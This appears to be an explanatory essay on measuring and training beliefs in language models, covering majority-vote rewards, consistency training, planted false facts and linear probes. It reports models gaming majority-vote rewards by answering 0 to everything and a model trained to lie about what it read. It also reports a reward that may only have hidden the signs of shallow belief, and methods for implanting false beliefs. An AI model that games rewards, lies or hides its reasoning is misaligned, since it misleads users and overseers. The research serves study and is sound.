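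The account covers only *revealed belief*, since a model that can lie may give answers it doesn't believe. But even an honest model's answer probabilities can differ from its credences. Suppose a model has 60% credence in the Baikal claim and training has rewarded it for correct answers. If it says yes 60% of the time, it has a 52% chance of being right (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always says yes, it has a 60% chance. The reward therefore favors always saying yes, which the formula would read as a credence of 100%. The formula overstates the beliefs of any model that has learned to give its best guess.

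When a model answers immediately, repeated sampling is just a slower and noisier way to estimate this credence. When it writes out its reasoning first, the probability of "yes" at the end reflects only that line of reasoning. Different lines can lead to different answers, and sampling whole replies averages over them.

### Measuring how concentrated the answers are

The simplest summary of repeated answers is the share of the most common one. *Sampling consistency* uses all the shares. It is one minus the normalized entropy:

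consistency = 1 − H ÷ log K, where H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of each different answer, and K is the number of possible answers. The entropy H is zero when every answer is the same and log K when all possible answers are equally common.

On a yes-or-no question, ten identical answers out of ten give a consistency of 1, nine give 0.53, and six give only 0.03, because six to four is close to an even split. The score doesn't show which answer is more common, so a developer also needs the share of each answer.

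An open-ended question has no fixed K. One option is to set K to the number of samples, since entropy is highest when every sample is different. Setting K to the number of distinct answers is a bad idea, because two answers given eight times each would then score the same as sixteen different answers.

The sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, also affects how consistent a model looks. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which turns a 60% share into 69%. At zero, the model always gives its most likely answer and looks perfectly consistent. The counts estimate the model's own distribution only at a temperature of 1.

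Another problem with open questions is that a model can word the same answer in different ways. If asked ten times for the deepest lake in the world, a model might reply "Lake Baikal" four times, "Baikal" three times, "Baikal, in Siberia" twice and "Lake Tanganyika" once. Treating these as four different answers gives a consistency of 0.44. *Semantic entropy* groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy, so there are nine answers for Baikal and one for Tanganyika, and consistency rises to 0.86.

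Another language model usually does the grouping. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure to group solutions by their line of reasoning. GPT-4o compared each new solution with one representative of each existing group, and a solution that matched none of them started a new group. This assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, which can be false. A judge might treat depths of 1,600 and 1,650 meters as the same, and 1,650 and 1,700 as the same, but not 1,600 and 1,700. The groups then depend on which answer came first.

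### Rewarding the majority answer

Sampling consistency becomes a training target when a model receives a reward for agreeing with itself. Zuo and colleagues introduced the best-known method in 2025 as *test-time reinforcement learning*, or TTRL. They wanted to improve a model's accuracy on questions without known answers. Rahman and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. Sample 16 replies to a question and extract the final answers.
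2. Treat the most common answer as if it were correct.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each reply with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Take the first eight replies, subtract their average reward from each reward, and divide by the standard deviation.
5. Make replies with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

If four of the eight replies match the majority, they score +1 each and the other four score −1. If seven match, they score only +0.38 each, and the one that doesn't scores −2.65. If all eight match, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The reward therefore penalizes the last differing answers heavily, and would not bring them back once they are gone.

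### How the leading answer takes over

A simplified case shows where this leads. Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the reward for each answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it. Each answer's expected reward is then its own share, and the average reward is

0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345

The first answer's reward is 0.055 above the average, so its share grows. The second's is 0.005 above, so its share barely grows, and the third's is 0.095 below, so its share shrinks. As the first answer's share grows, the average reward rises and soon exceeds the second answer's reward. The table shows the shares when each round of training multiplies them by e^(reward) and rescales them.

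| Round | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average reward | Sampling consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.345 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 42% | 35% | 23% | 0.353 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 97% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.94 | 0.87 |

This calculation doesn't use the correct answer. Accuracy on the question rises from 40% to nearly 100% if the first answer is right and falls from 35% to nearly zero if the second is right, but the reward and the consistency rise by the same amount in both cases.

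Training on a real majority vote changes the model faster because only the winning answer is rewarded. If a model says "yes" 60% of the time, "yes" wins a vote among 15 samples about 79% of the time. The outcome also depends partly on chance, since the other 21% of votes reward "no". When the lead is small, a few early votes can put the runner-up ahead, and training then entrenches that answer instead.

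*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The proof assumes that the KL penalty is small, that the most likely answer wins each vote, and that each answer to each question has its own adjustable score, so that training on one question doesn't affect any other.

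A strong KL penalty would prevent the takeover. In the three-answer case, setting β = 1 would hold the first answer at about 43%. But it would interfere with ordinary learning just as much. Under the same penalty, a reward for the correct answer could raise it only from 25% to 48%. In practice, developers use much weaker penalties. Rahman and colleagues set β to 0.001, and Zhang and colleagues started at 0.0001.

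### Collapse in actual models

Rahman and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems with majority-vote rewards and tracked their accuracy on separate tests. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been pre-trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, kept improving. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's reward on mathematics kept rising while its test accuracy fell. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

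By step 846, Qwen2.5-3B was answering 0 regardless of the question. On a problem about preparing a sugar solution of a given strength, the model correctly worked out that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another, about the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque and friction, its reasoning contained the right formula, but its final answer was again 0. Both replies received the full reward because the final answer in all the other samples was also 0.

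This is worse than the three-answer case, in which training at least strengthened an answer the model already favored. In the sucrose problem, 0 was probably never the leading answer. But a network uses the same parameters for every question, so it can learn one habit that makes its answers agree on all of them, which the proof's assumptions rule out. The KL penalty was too small to prevent this. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to certainty adds 13.8 units of KL, which lowers the reward by only 0.014 at β = 0.001. Zhang and colleagues had described a model that answers 0 to every mathematics problem as a hypothetical way to cheat a majority vote, about ten months before Rahman and colleagues reported a real case.

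Sampling consistency fails here as a measure of belief, because it would count the model as certain that the answer is 0 even though the model has just derived 68.4 grams.

Rahman and colleagues also tested a reward called *self-certainty*, which involves no vote and increases as the model's next-token probabilities become more concentrated. Training with it collapsed in every setting. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had handled majority-vote rewards, collapsed after only about 200 steps on mathematics.

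Agreement among a model's answers can also rise faster than its accuracy without a visible collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, once with majority votes and once with the true answers. The share of the most common answer rose much faster with votes and soon reached its limit. Accuracy stopped improving around step 125. The model had settled on its answers early, and many were wrong.

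| Accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.5% | 33.1% | 59.1% |
| Trained on majority votes | 22.1% | 52.3% | 80.4% |
| Trained on true answers | 62.7% | 82.6% | 90.8% |
| Share of the possible gain that votes achieved | 26% | 39% | 67% |

The bottom row follows from the other three. Training on votes achieves the most where the model was already fairly good, as expected if training mainly strengthens the answer the model already gives most often. The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting because this kind of training uses the test questions themselves, so a model trained on the true answers can partly memorize them.

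### Why voting often works anyway

Even on AIME, where most of its original answers were wrong, the model trained on votes ended up three times as accurate as before. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between votes and true answers when they trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on others. These are their results on MATH-500:

| Model | Before training | Vote among 4 samples, no training | Trained on majority votes | Trained on true answers |
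|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.0% | 49.6% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 66.2% | 67.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

A model's most common answer is right more often than a single answer sampled at random. Making that answer more likely therefore helps on more questions than it hurts, as long as the model is already reasonably good at the subject.

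Another, subtler reason is what Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a hard problem. Four agree on a wrong value, one is right, and the other eleven are wrong in eleven different ways. The vote picks the wrong value, but the eleven scattered answers still get a reward of 0, as they would if the right answer were known, so 11 of the 16 rewards are correct. Yang and colleagues blame the same mechanism for making models converge quickly on consistent mistakes. In the example, training makes only the four answers that share the wrong value more likely.

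This defense is seriously limited for training on beliefs, because many of the claims whose strength a developer wants to measure are true-or-false, and all wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same. If ten of 16 sampled answers are an incorrect "yes", those ten get a reward of 1 and the six correct ones get 0, so every reward is wrong.

Models can tolerate many wrong labels in some subjects. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues took 2,048 training problems and replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, which is roughly what a mistaken vote would choose. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most models learned about as well as before. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% were replaced, while Llama got worse when 50% or more were replaced.

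It is puzzling, then, that voting led to collapse so often. A likely explanation is that the corrupted answers stayed fixed during training. A model can't match a fixed list of wrong answers by outputting 0 for every question, but it can match labels set by its own votes that way, because those labels all become 0 too.

The amount of training probably matters as well. Zhang and colleagues got good results from majority votes with Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, the same model that failed for Rahman and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues went through their data once, while Rahman and colleagues, using 64 problems per step, had gone through their 1,024 problems about 31 times by step 500. But Zhang and colleagues also saw performance under majority voting collapse as training continued, so a single pass does not guarantee good results.

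What a model learned before reinforcement learning also affects whether majority-vote training helps. Rahman and colleagues first trained the base version of Llama3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with written-out reasoning, and majority-vote training then improved it. Majority-vote training did not improve the model when they had used the same problems with only the final solutions. It worked best when they had also trained the model on 52 billion tokens of additional mathematical text. They think the results depend on whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. If it does, strengthening an answer also strengthens the reasoning that leads to it.

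### Can exploration prevent lock-in?

Rewarding variety is an obvious remedy if answers become uniform too early. Zhang and colleagues combined a "curiosity" bonus for less predictable reasoning steps with their own reward, CoVo. CoVo is computed by finding which of the sampled final answers is most likely from each of several points in a model's reasoning. A reply earns a high reward if most points already lead to its own answer, and a low one if some late point still leads to a different answer. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, an average of 82% of the points in correct replies led to the reply's own answer, compared with 24% in incorrect replies.

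This reward would penalize a reply that derives 68.4 grams and then answers 0, provided some other sample still answers 68.4. If every sample answers 0, there is no other answer to compare with. CoVo can therefore discourage samples from converging on one answer, but it can't detect the convergence once it is complete.

The curiosity bonus itself contributed little. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.0% on MATH-500 without it and 68.2% with it. On the AMC test, the bonus raised the score from 42.5% to 47.5%, a difference of two problems out of 40. When the bonus was the only reward, accuracy fell below the untrained model's.

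Yang and colleagues instead gave less weight to questions on which the model gives few distinct answers. The threshold is one distinct answer per ten samples, so with 32 samples, a question with three or fewer distinct answers gets less weight. They combined this with a better way of choosing the winning answer, and accuracy on AIME went from 22.1% to 23.5%, still far below the 62.7% from true answers. This rule would work badly for true-or-false claims, which have at most two answers and would nearly always fall below the threshold.

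Varied solutions are not a reliable sign that a model will do well on new problems. When Rahman and colleagues trained on only eight mathematics problems with true answers, Llama produced more varied solutions than Qwen but did worse on new problems. Llama reached its maximum reward in 55 steps, compared with 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but its reasoning often did not support its answers. The models that did best on new problems had the most variety among solutions whose reasoning did support the answer. So an exploration bonus is most likely to help when a model already has several sound ways of reaching an answer.

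A bonus that prevents collapse may still not preserve the original belief. For example, we can add a bonus of −α × ln(share), which is larger for rarer answers, to the earlier simplified reward, with two possible answers. With α = 0.3, the leading answer ends up at about 95% whether it started at 55% or at 90%. With α = 0.6, both answers end up at 50%. The final shares depend on the strength of the bonus, and at most they show which answer was originally ahead. A KL penalty preserves more of the original belief because it pulls the model toward its earlier probabilities rather than toward an even split.

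### What consistency means after training

Before a model is trained to answer consistently, it holds an answer it gives 90% of the time more firmly than one it gives 40% of the time. After training, it may give both answers nearly 100% of the time, so a developer who sees only the trained model can't tell which one it held more firmly before.

Training on true answers has a similar effect, since it rewards a model for always giving its best guess. Zhang and colleagues measured the entropy of the words in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's reasoning on mathematics problems. The entropy was 0.150 before training, 0.065 after training on majority votes and 0.033 after training on true answers. These figures measure variety in the reasoning, not in the final answers, but they suggest that developers should be careful about inferring belief from consistency in any model trained with reinforcement learning.

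If a model keeps giving different answers even after training that rewards agreement, it probably has no settled view on the question. A developer can also measure consistency before training and save the results, or save a copy of the earlier model to sample from later. Either one shows how firmly the model held each answer before training, but not whether training has since changed the model's belief or only its final answers. Finding that out requires a different check, such as rewording the question to see whether the answer stays the same.

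## Belief as what holds across rewordings and uses

On the *dispositional* view, a model believes something if it tends to answer and act accordingly, even when the wording, pressure or task changes. It seems wrong to credit a model with a firm belief that Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika if it answers yes 97 times out of 100 to one wording of the question but no to another. It also seems wrong if the model always answers yes but, when planning a survey, gives the longer cable to the team going to Tanganyika.

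We already judge people's beliefs this way. Someone who believes a shop closes at six will say so if asked, but will also set off in time and won't suggest meeting there at seven. The view also suits honesty training, since users care what a model believes largely because they want to know what it will say and do next. It can also be applied without knowing the correct answers. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* that when nobody can verify a model's reasoning, it may still be fairly easy to check whether the model reasons the same way in another context.

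A model's belief can stay the same while its answers change. In 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues trained models using a judge that was deliberately wrong about fruit. One, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, learned to contradict whatever it had just read. After reading that apples have low potassium, it answered that they were known for high potassium, and after reading the opposite, it answered that they were not a good source. The model must have registered the content of both passages to contradict them, so Hofstätter and colleagues conclude that it was lying. On the dispositional view, we attribute to a model the belief that best explains its whole pattern of behavior, and giving the same answer every time is only the simplest pattern.

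### From rewordings to actions

*Paraphrase consistency* is the share of wordings of a question for which a model gives the same answer. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested how well it predicts whether the answer is right. They used 7,731 facts, with five wordings of each and a fixed list of possible answers.

Counting how many wordings produce the same answer can reveal doubt that a single wording hides, but the count is coarse, because five wordings allow only five scores, and it ignores the model's probabilities. A combined score that uses those probabilities did better. It adds up the probabilities for the chosen answer across the wordings where that answer came first, then divides by five. If four wordings favor Baikal with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the count gives 80% and the combined score gives 64%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the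 Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.130 using the probability from one wording, 0.110 using the count and 0.076 using the combined score. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 0.155, 0.153 and 0.095, so counting alone barely helped.

Rewordings are the narrowest test. A developer can also ask questions whose answers ought to follow from the belief:

| Test | Example | Answer that fits the belief |
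|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Is Tanganyika the shallower of the two? | Yes |
| Negation | Is it false that Baikal is deeper than Tanganyika? | No |
| Neighboring question | Which lake is the deepest in the world? | Baikal |
| Consequence | A cable just reaches Tanganyika's deepest point. Will it reach Baikal's? | No |
| Action | Divide a long cable and a short one between two survey teams | The long one goes to Baikal |

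Different failures on these tests mean different things. A model that answers yes to both the claim and its negation has contradicted itself. A model that names some third lake as the world's deepest could still think, without contradiction, that Baikal is deeper than Tanganyika. A wrong answer about the cable may come from poor reasoning.

Testing belief through actions also takes more than one scenario. Hofstätter and colleagues tested a model that kept answering that bananas were green. When it had to suggest a fruit for a child whose favorite color was yellow, it chose an apple over a banana. When an artist wanted a splash of yellow in a still life, it chose the banana. Either scenario alone would have given a clear answer about whether the model believed bananas were green, but the two answers conflict.

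### Pressure and stubbornness

Giving the same answer in every sample is weak evidence that a model will keep that answer when the context changes. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples and added misleading context, such as a report that six other AI agents had given a different answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

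They could partly predict which answers would give way by testing what else the model knew about the subject. Their score multiplies the share of right answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for *m* neighboring questions:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

A model that always gets the main question right, and gets four related questions right 100%, 100%, 50% and 50% of the time, scores 0.71. If it never gets one of the four right, it scores zero. Among answers the model gave every time it was sampled, social pressure lowered accuracy by 18% for those with the top 35% of scores and by 29% for those with the bottom 35%. This supports the idea that a belief is firmer when the model also knows related facts. But the score measures robust knowledge, which is narrower than belief. It counts only correct answers, so a model with a false belief about Tanganyika and a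 full set of matching false beliefs would score zero.

Using pressure as a test has a deeper problem, which is that giving way is sometimes reasonable. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer and then hears six others disagree may be right to change their mind. Giving way can reflect weak belief, flattery or sensible updating, and holding firm can reflect strong belief or ignoring evidence. So a developer needs to separate cues that carry evidence from cues that don't. If the question is how deep a lake is, a new sonar survey is much stronger evidence than a user's bare preference for one answer. A model that ignored the survey would give worse answers about the lake, however consistent they were.

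### Planting false beliefs

The most thorough application of the dispositional view comes from experiments that deliberately give models false beliefs. A model may already have known a true fact, so researchers use false ones to be sure that the belief came from the experiment. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines *belief depth* as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from pre-training. Belief depth has three parts: *generality* (the model uses the fact in related tasks), *robustness* (it keeps the fact under scrutiny and challenge) and *internal representation* (its representation of the fact resembles that of true statements).

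They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from invented news events, through subtle errors (Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air), to egregious ones (gravity follows an inverse-cube law). For each, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, and then tried three methods:

- *Prompting.* Another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions stating the fact, and they kept the most effective.
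- *Direct editing.* An algorithm changed the model's weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F as the best temperature for baking a cake.
- *Synthetic documents.* They trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the fact as true. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents, without which the model tended to bring the fact up when answering unrelated questions.

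The tests of generality used tasks that never mentioned the fact. A model given the false fact that cakes should be baked at 450°F might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature. A separate model judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well, though less so when the fact was egregiously false, and direct editing mostly failed.

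The two successful methods, prompting and training on documents, gave different results in the robustness tests. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked them to find the errors in a passage that assumed the fact, and had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet argue against it in a four-turn debate. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, again except for egregious facts, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude of it. Letting a similarly trained Qwen model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference.

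So a developer who tested only oven code and maintenance budgets would have concluded that the prompted models believed claims they abandoned when challenged. The models may have been answering as if the premise were true, as people do when they answer questions about a novel.

The internal tests used linear probes. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted facts as true, apart from the egregious ones. It did so whether the facts were implanted by prompting or through synthetic documents, so it missed the difference between the two methods that the challenges had exposed. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to tell them apart, always testing on a topic left out of the probes' training. These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed three of the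 five invented events set before the model's training data ended and all of those set after. Identifying a fact as false does not prove that the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web text and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

### The model that half believed in inverse-cube gravity

Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter, whereas under an inverse-cube law the force would fall to an eighth. The model trained on documents about this false law used it to solve physics problems, and its belief about gravity also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to critique a passage stating the law, it correctly called the law false.

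Neither behavior looks like a slip. One could say that the model believes the real law but has learned to do exercises with the false one, that it believes the false law but the word "critique" triggers a search for anything unusual, or that it has no single belief about gravity. The dispositional view supports the last answer, because on this view a belief consists only of such dispositions, and here they conflict.

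That is reasonable as philosophy but awkward for training, which needs a number. Suppose the model relies on the false law in nine of ten physics problems and defends it in none of ten critiques. The average is 45%, but the model doesn't behave as if it were 45% sure in either setting. The average also depends on how many tests of each kind the developer wrote. A developer can report the two rates separately, or decide in advance which uses matter most, but can't derive the right weights from the model.

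Smith and colleagues suggest that whether a belief holds across contexts depends mostly on its content and much less on how the model acquired it. If so, a training method that produces deep beliefs on some topics may not do so on others, and developers have to test the particular beliefs they care about.

### Training a model to keep its answer

*Consistency training* turns this view into a training target. Its usual purpose is to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with whatever the user seems to think. Chua and colleagues introduced the version that developers now use, and Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested it on newer models. It works as follows:

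1. Give the model a question with no hint of the user's opinion (the *clean* prompt) and save its reply.
2. Add an opinion to the question, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" (the *wrapped* prompt).
3. Train the model to give the saved reply to the wrapped prompt.

Nobody has to know the correct answer. The model supplies its own target, and the target stays fixed during training.

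Irpan and colleagues also tried a version that works on activations. It penalizes the squared difference between the model's activations on the wrapped prompt and its original activations on the clean one, over the closing stretch of text that both prompts share. They measured how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested:

| Model | Before training | Trained on replies | Trained on activations |
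|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

For the Gemma models, both versions removed roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the failures. Gemini, which had less room to improve, gained little. Accuracy on the same kind of question without a suggested answer changed by no more than about two and a half points. When Gemini was trained on replies from the much older GPT-3.5 instead of its own, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it resisted wrong suggestions less often than before.

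The user is always wrong in these test questions, so a model that had learned to avoid whatever the user suggests would score as well as one that had learned to ignore the suggestion. Chua and colleagues guarded against this in training by picking the suggested answer at random, so that it was sometimes right. A developer could check for this avoidance after training by testing whether the model still gives correct answers when the user suggests them.

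If a sycophantic model believed its clean answer all along, this training changes only what it says under pressure, and so makes it more honest. The evidence on whether that happened is mixed. In Gemma 3 4B, training on replies moved the activations for the prompts with and without pressure further apart, even though the answers came to agree. Training on activations brought them closer together but barely raised the probability of the exact clean reply. So two models can become similarly resistant to flattery through different internal changes, and we can't tell from their answers which change took place.

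One advantage of consistency training over rewarding the majority answer is that it teaches the model to be as unsure under pressure as it was without it, at least when the saved replies are random samples. Suppose a model says yes to 60% of clean prompts of a certain kind, so about 60% of the saved replies are "yes". The training loss is the negative logarithmic score, which is lowest when the model also says yes to 60% of the wrapped prompts. Rewarding the majority answer would push that figure towards 100%.

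### Resistance to flattery does not carry over to rewording

Training a model to ignore opinions can also make it steadier against other influences, but to a lesser degree. In the original experiments with GPT-3.5, Chua and colleagues trained against suggested answers and tested eight other influences, such as a misleading example or the question "Are you sure?" Training cut the effect of suggested answers by 86% on new tasks and the effect of the other influences by 37% on average.

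The training did not make answers more consistent across rewordings. The researchers had GPT-4 write ten versions of each of 600 questions and measured the entropy of the model's answers across versions. An even split between two answers would give an entropy of 1 bit. GPT-3.5 scored 1.01 bits before the training and 1.10 after, and a comparison model trained only on its own answers to clean prompts also ended at 1.10. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so there was room to improve. These models are old, but the result is a good reason to distrust general claims about consistency, because a model can learn to ignore one kind of irrelevant change and remain just as sensitive to another.

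### What a reward for agreement leaves open

The obvious remedy is to train on rewordings directly. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a reward for models that answer from retrieved documents, based on how similar a model's answers are across paraphrases of the same question. An answer can therefore receive a reward even if its wording differs from the reference answer.

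If agreement across rewordings is the whole reward, though, a model can earn all of it by answering yes to every question. Adding negations rules this out, because a model that says yes to "Is Baikal deeper than Tanganyika?" must now say no to "Is it false that Baikal is deeper than Tanganyika?" But the model could still learn to say yes unless the question contains a word like "not" or "false". Swapping the lakes rules that out too, since Baikal and Tanganyika can't each be deeper than the other.

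| What the model does | Rewordings agree | Negations differ | Swapped lakes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes to everything | Yes | No | No |
| Says yes unless it sees "not" or "false" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reverses every comparison of depth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports an accurate belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No further test of this sort can separate the last two rows. Five lakes make ten pairs to compare, which can be answered in 1,024 ways. To be consistent, the answers must put A deeper than C whenever they put A deeper than B and B deeper than C, which leaves 120 possible rankings. Only one is right, but its reverse is just as coherent. Probes that search activations for whatever flips between a claim and its negation have the same ambiguity. Asking more questions about logic makes a false system of answers harder to maintain, but not impossible.

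False answers like these would be honest if the model believed them. But a model that learned to state the reversed ranking because that answer scored well, and still packs the long cable for Baikal, does not believe it. Including actions in the reward would penalize that mismatch, but the model could also remove it by acting on the false ranking, in which case training would have changed the belief to fit the statement.

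### Fixed answers and slow teachers

Another way to prevent empty agreement is to take the target from somewhere other than the model's current answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, compared several ways of doing this in mathematics. In their first method, the majority answer to a reworded question served as the correct answer to the original, and the other way round. In another, a *teacher*, a slowly changing copy of the model, supplied the majority answer. A third combined the two. This is how Qwen3-4B did on the MATH-500 test after training on two different sets of problems:

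| Source of the target answer | Trained on MATH | Trained on DAPO-14k |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Majority on the same wording | 77.4% | 73.4% |
| Majority on the other wording | 78.8% | 73.8% |
| Slow teacher | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Slow teacher on the other wording | 78.6% | 79.2% |
| True answers | 78.6% | 83.6% |

Rewording alone kept training stable on the MATH problems, but training on DAPO-14k still collapsed. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the MATH problems lend themselves to more varied rewordings. The same model answers both versions, so agreement between its answers is not independent evidence that they are correct. If the model starts answering 0 to everything, as models have done under majority-vote rewards, its answers to the two versions will always match. In their 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang,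 Fu and colleagues say more generally that rewards become more open to shared errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

The slow teacher breaks this loop because it lags behind the model. After each step, its parameters become a weighted average of their old values and the current model's, with a weight on the old values that rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. The old parameters' share of the average falls to half after 69 steps at 0.99 and after about 6,900 at 0.9999. If the model suddenly started answering 0, its answers would differ from the teacher's and it would lose the reward. This protection is temporary, because bad behavior that lasted long enough would reach the teacher too.

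A completely frozen teacher can't acquire the habit, but it can't improve either. Freezing the teacher lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 1.6 to 4.8 points across two models and both training sets. A frozen teacher also keeps every mistake it started with. If the original model answers that Tanganyika is deeper, training spreads that answer to every wording and context.

Xu and colleagues first taught a Qwen2.5 model 100 facts that were new to it, then trained it to give the same distribution of answers with added context as a frozen copy gave without any. Average accuracy under misleading context rose to 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best ordinary way of teaching the facts. But a model that met this objective perfectly would give answers that didn't depend on context at all. They warn that someone could use the method to protect false information against correction.

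### When belief depth becomes the reward

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained against a measure of belief depth. They wanted one model that would believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt, to avoid training a new model for every fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tags. On simple questions about facts left out of training, the original model acted on the tagged fact without mentioning its source 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000.

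The model still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts state" something, which suggests it was following an instruction. So the researchers added reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the tags, even in its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. Scores rose further on most tests kept out of training, and on some they matched those of models trained on documents about that one fact. But when a question took the true fact for granted, the model stuck to the false one slightly less often than before.

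Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the reward may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tags without changing how much it believed the facts. Those mentions had been the plainest sign of shallow belief, and the reward removed them whether or not the belief had deepened. They also looked in the model's middle layers for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong" while it answered. They found almost none before or after reinforcement learning, so this check could not show whether the reward had deepened the belief.

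## Belief as an internal state read by a linear probe

The first three measures depend on what a model writes, so a model that misreported a belief consistently enough could pass all of them. A *linear probe* avoids this problem by reading the model's activations as the model processes a claim such as "Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika". A developer can use a probe even for a claim that the model never discusses.

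Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and that one trained to get high ratings may make mistakes the raters can't detect. But keeping track of what is true helps with many tasks, so a model may represent the truth even while it writes something else. To test this, they put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of their models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of a probe on the same model's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have still represented the right answers while it imitated the wrong ones.

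A gap between a probe and a model's answers does not prove that the model is lying, though. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) notes that probes tend to be more accurate than answers and that some researchers have therefore concluded that models lie, but that the gap might have other causes. One appears in the results from Burns and colleagues, whose models leaned towards particular answers whatever the question. Such a bias can make answers wrong without the model concealing anything. Averaged over five models, the answers were right 62.8% of the time and the probes 71.2%. Correcting for the bias, so that each of the two possible answers came up equally often, raised the accuracy of the answers to 67.2%, which closes about half the gap.

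### Fitting a probe to labeled statements

The developer collects hundreds or thousands of statements known to be true or false, and labels the true ones 1 and the false ones 0. The developer then runs the model on each statement and saves the activations from one layer at the last token. Those activations are used because at an earlier token, such as "Baikal" in the example sentence, the model has not yet processed the comparison with Tanganyika.

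The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

reading = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here the x's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A real layer has thousands of activations per token, but suppose there were only two. If they were 0.8 and 0.5, with weights of 1.5 and −2 and a constant of zero, z would be 0.2 and the reading would be 0.55, as in the Baikal example. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights and the constant so that true statements get high readings and false ones low readings, usually by minimizing the negative logarithmic score. Fitting does not change the language model. Developers often fit one probe per layer and keep the one that does best on statements they left out of the fitting.

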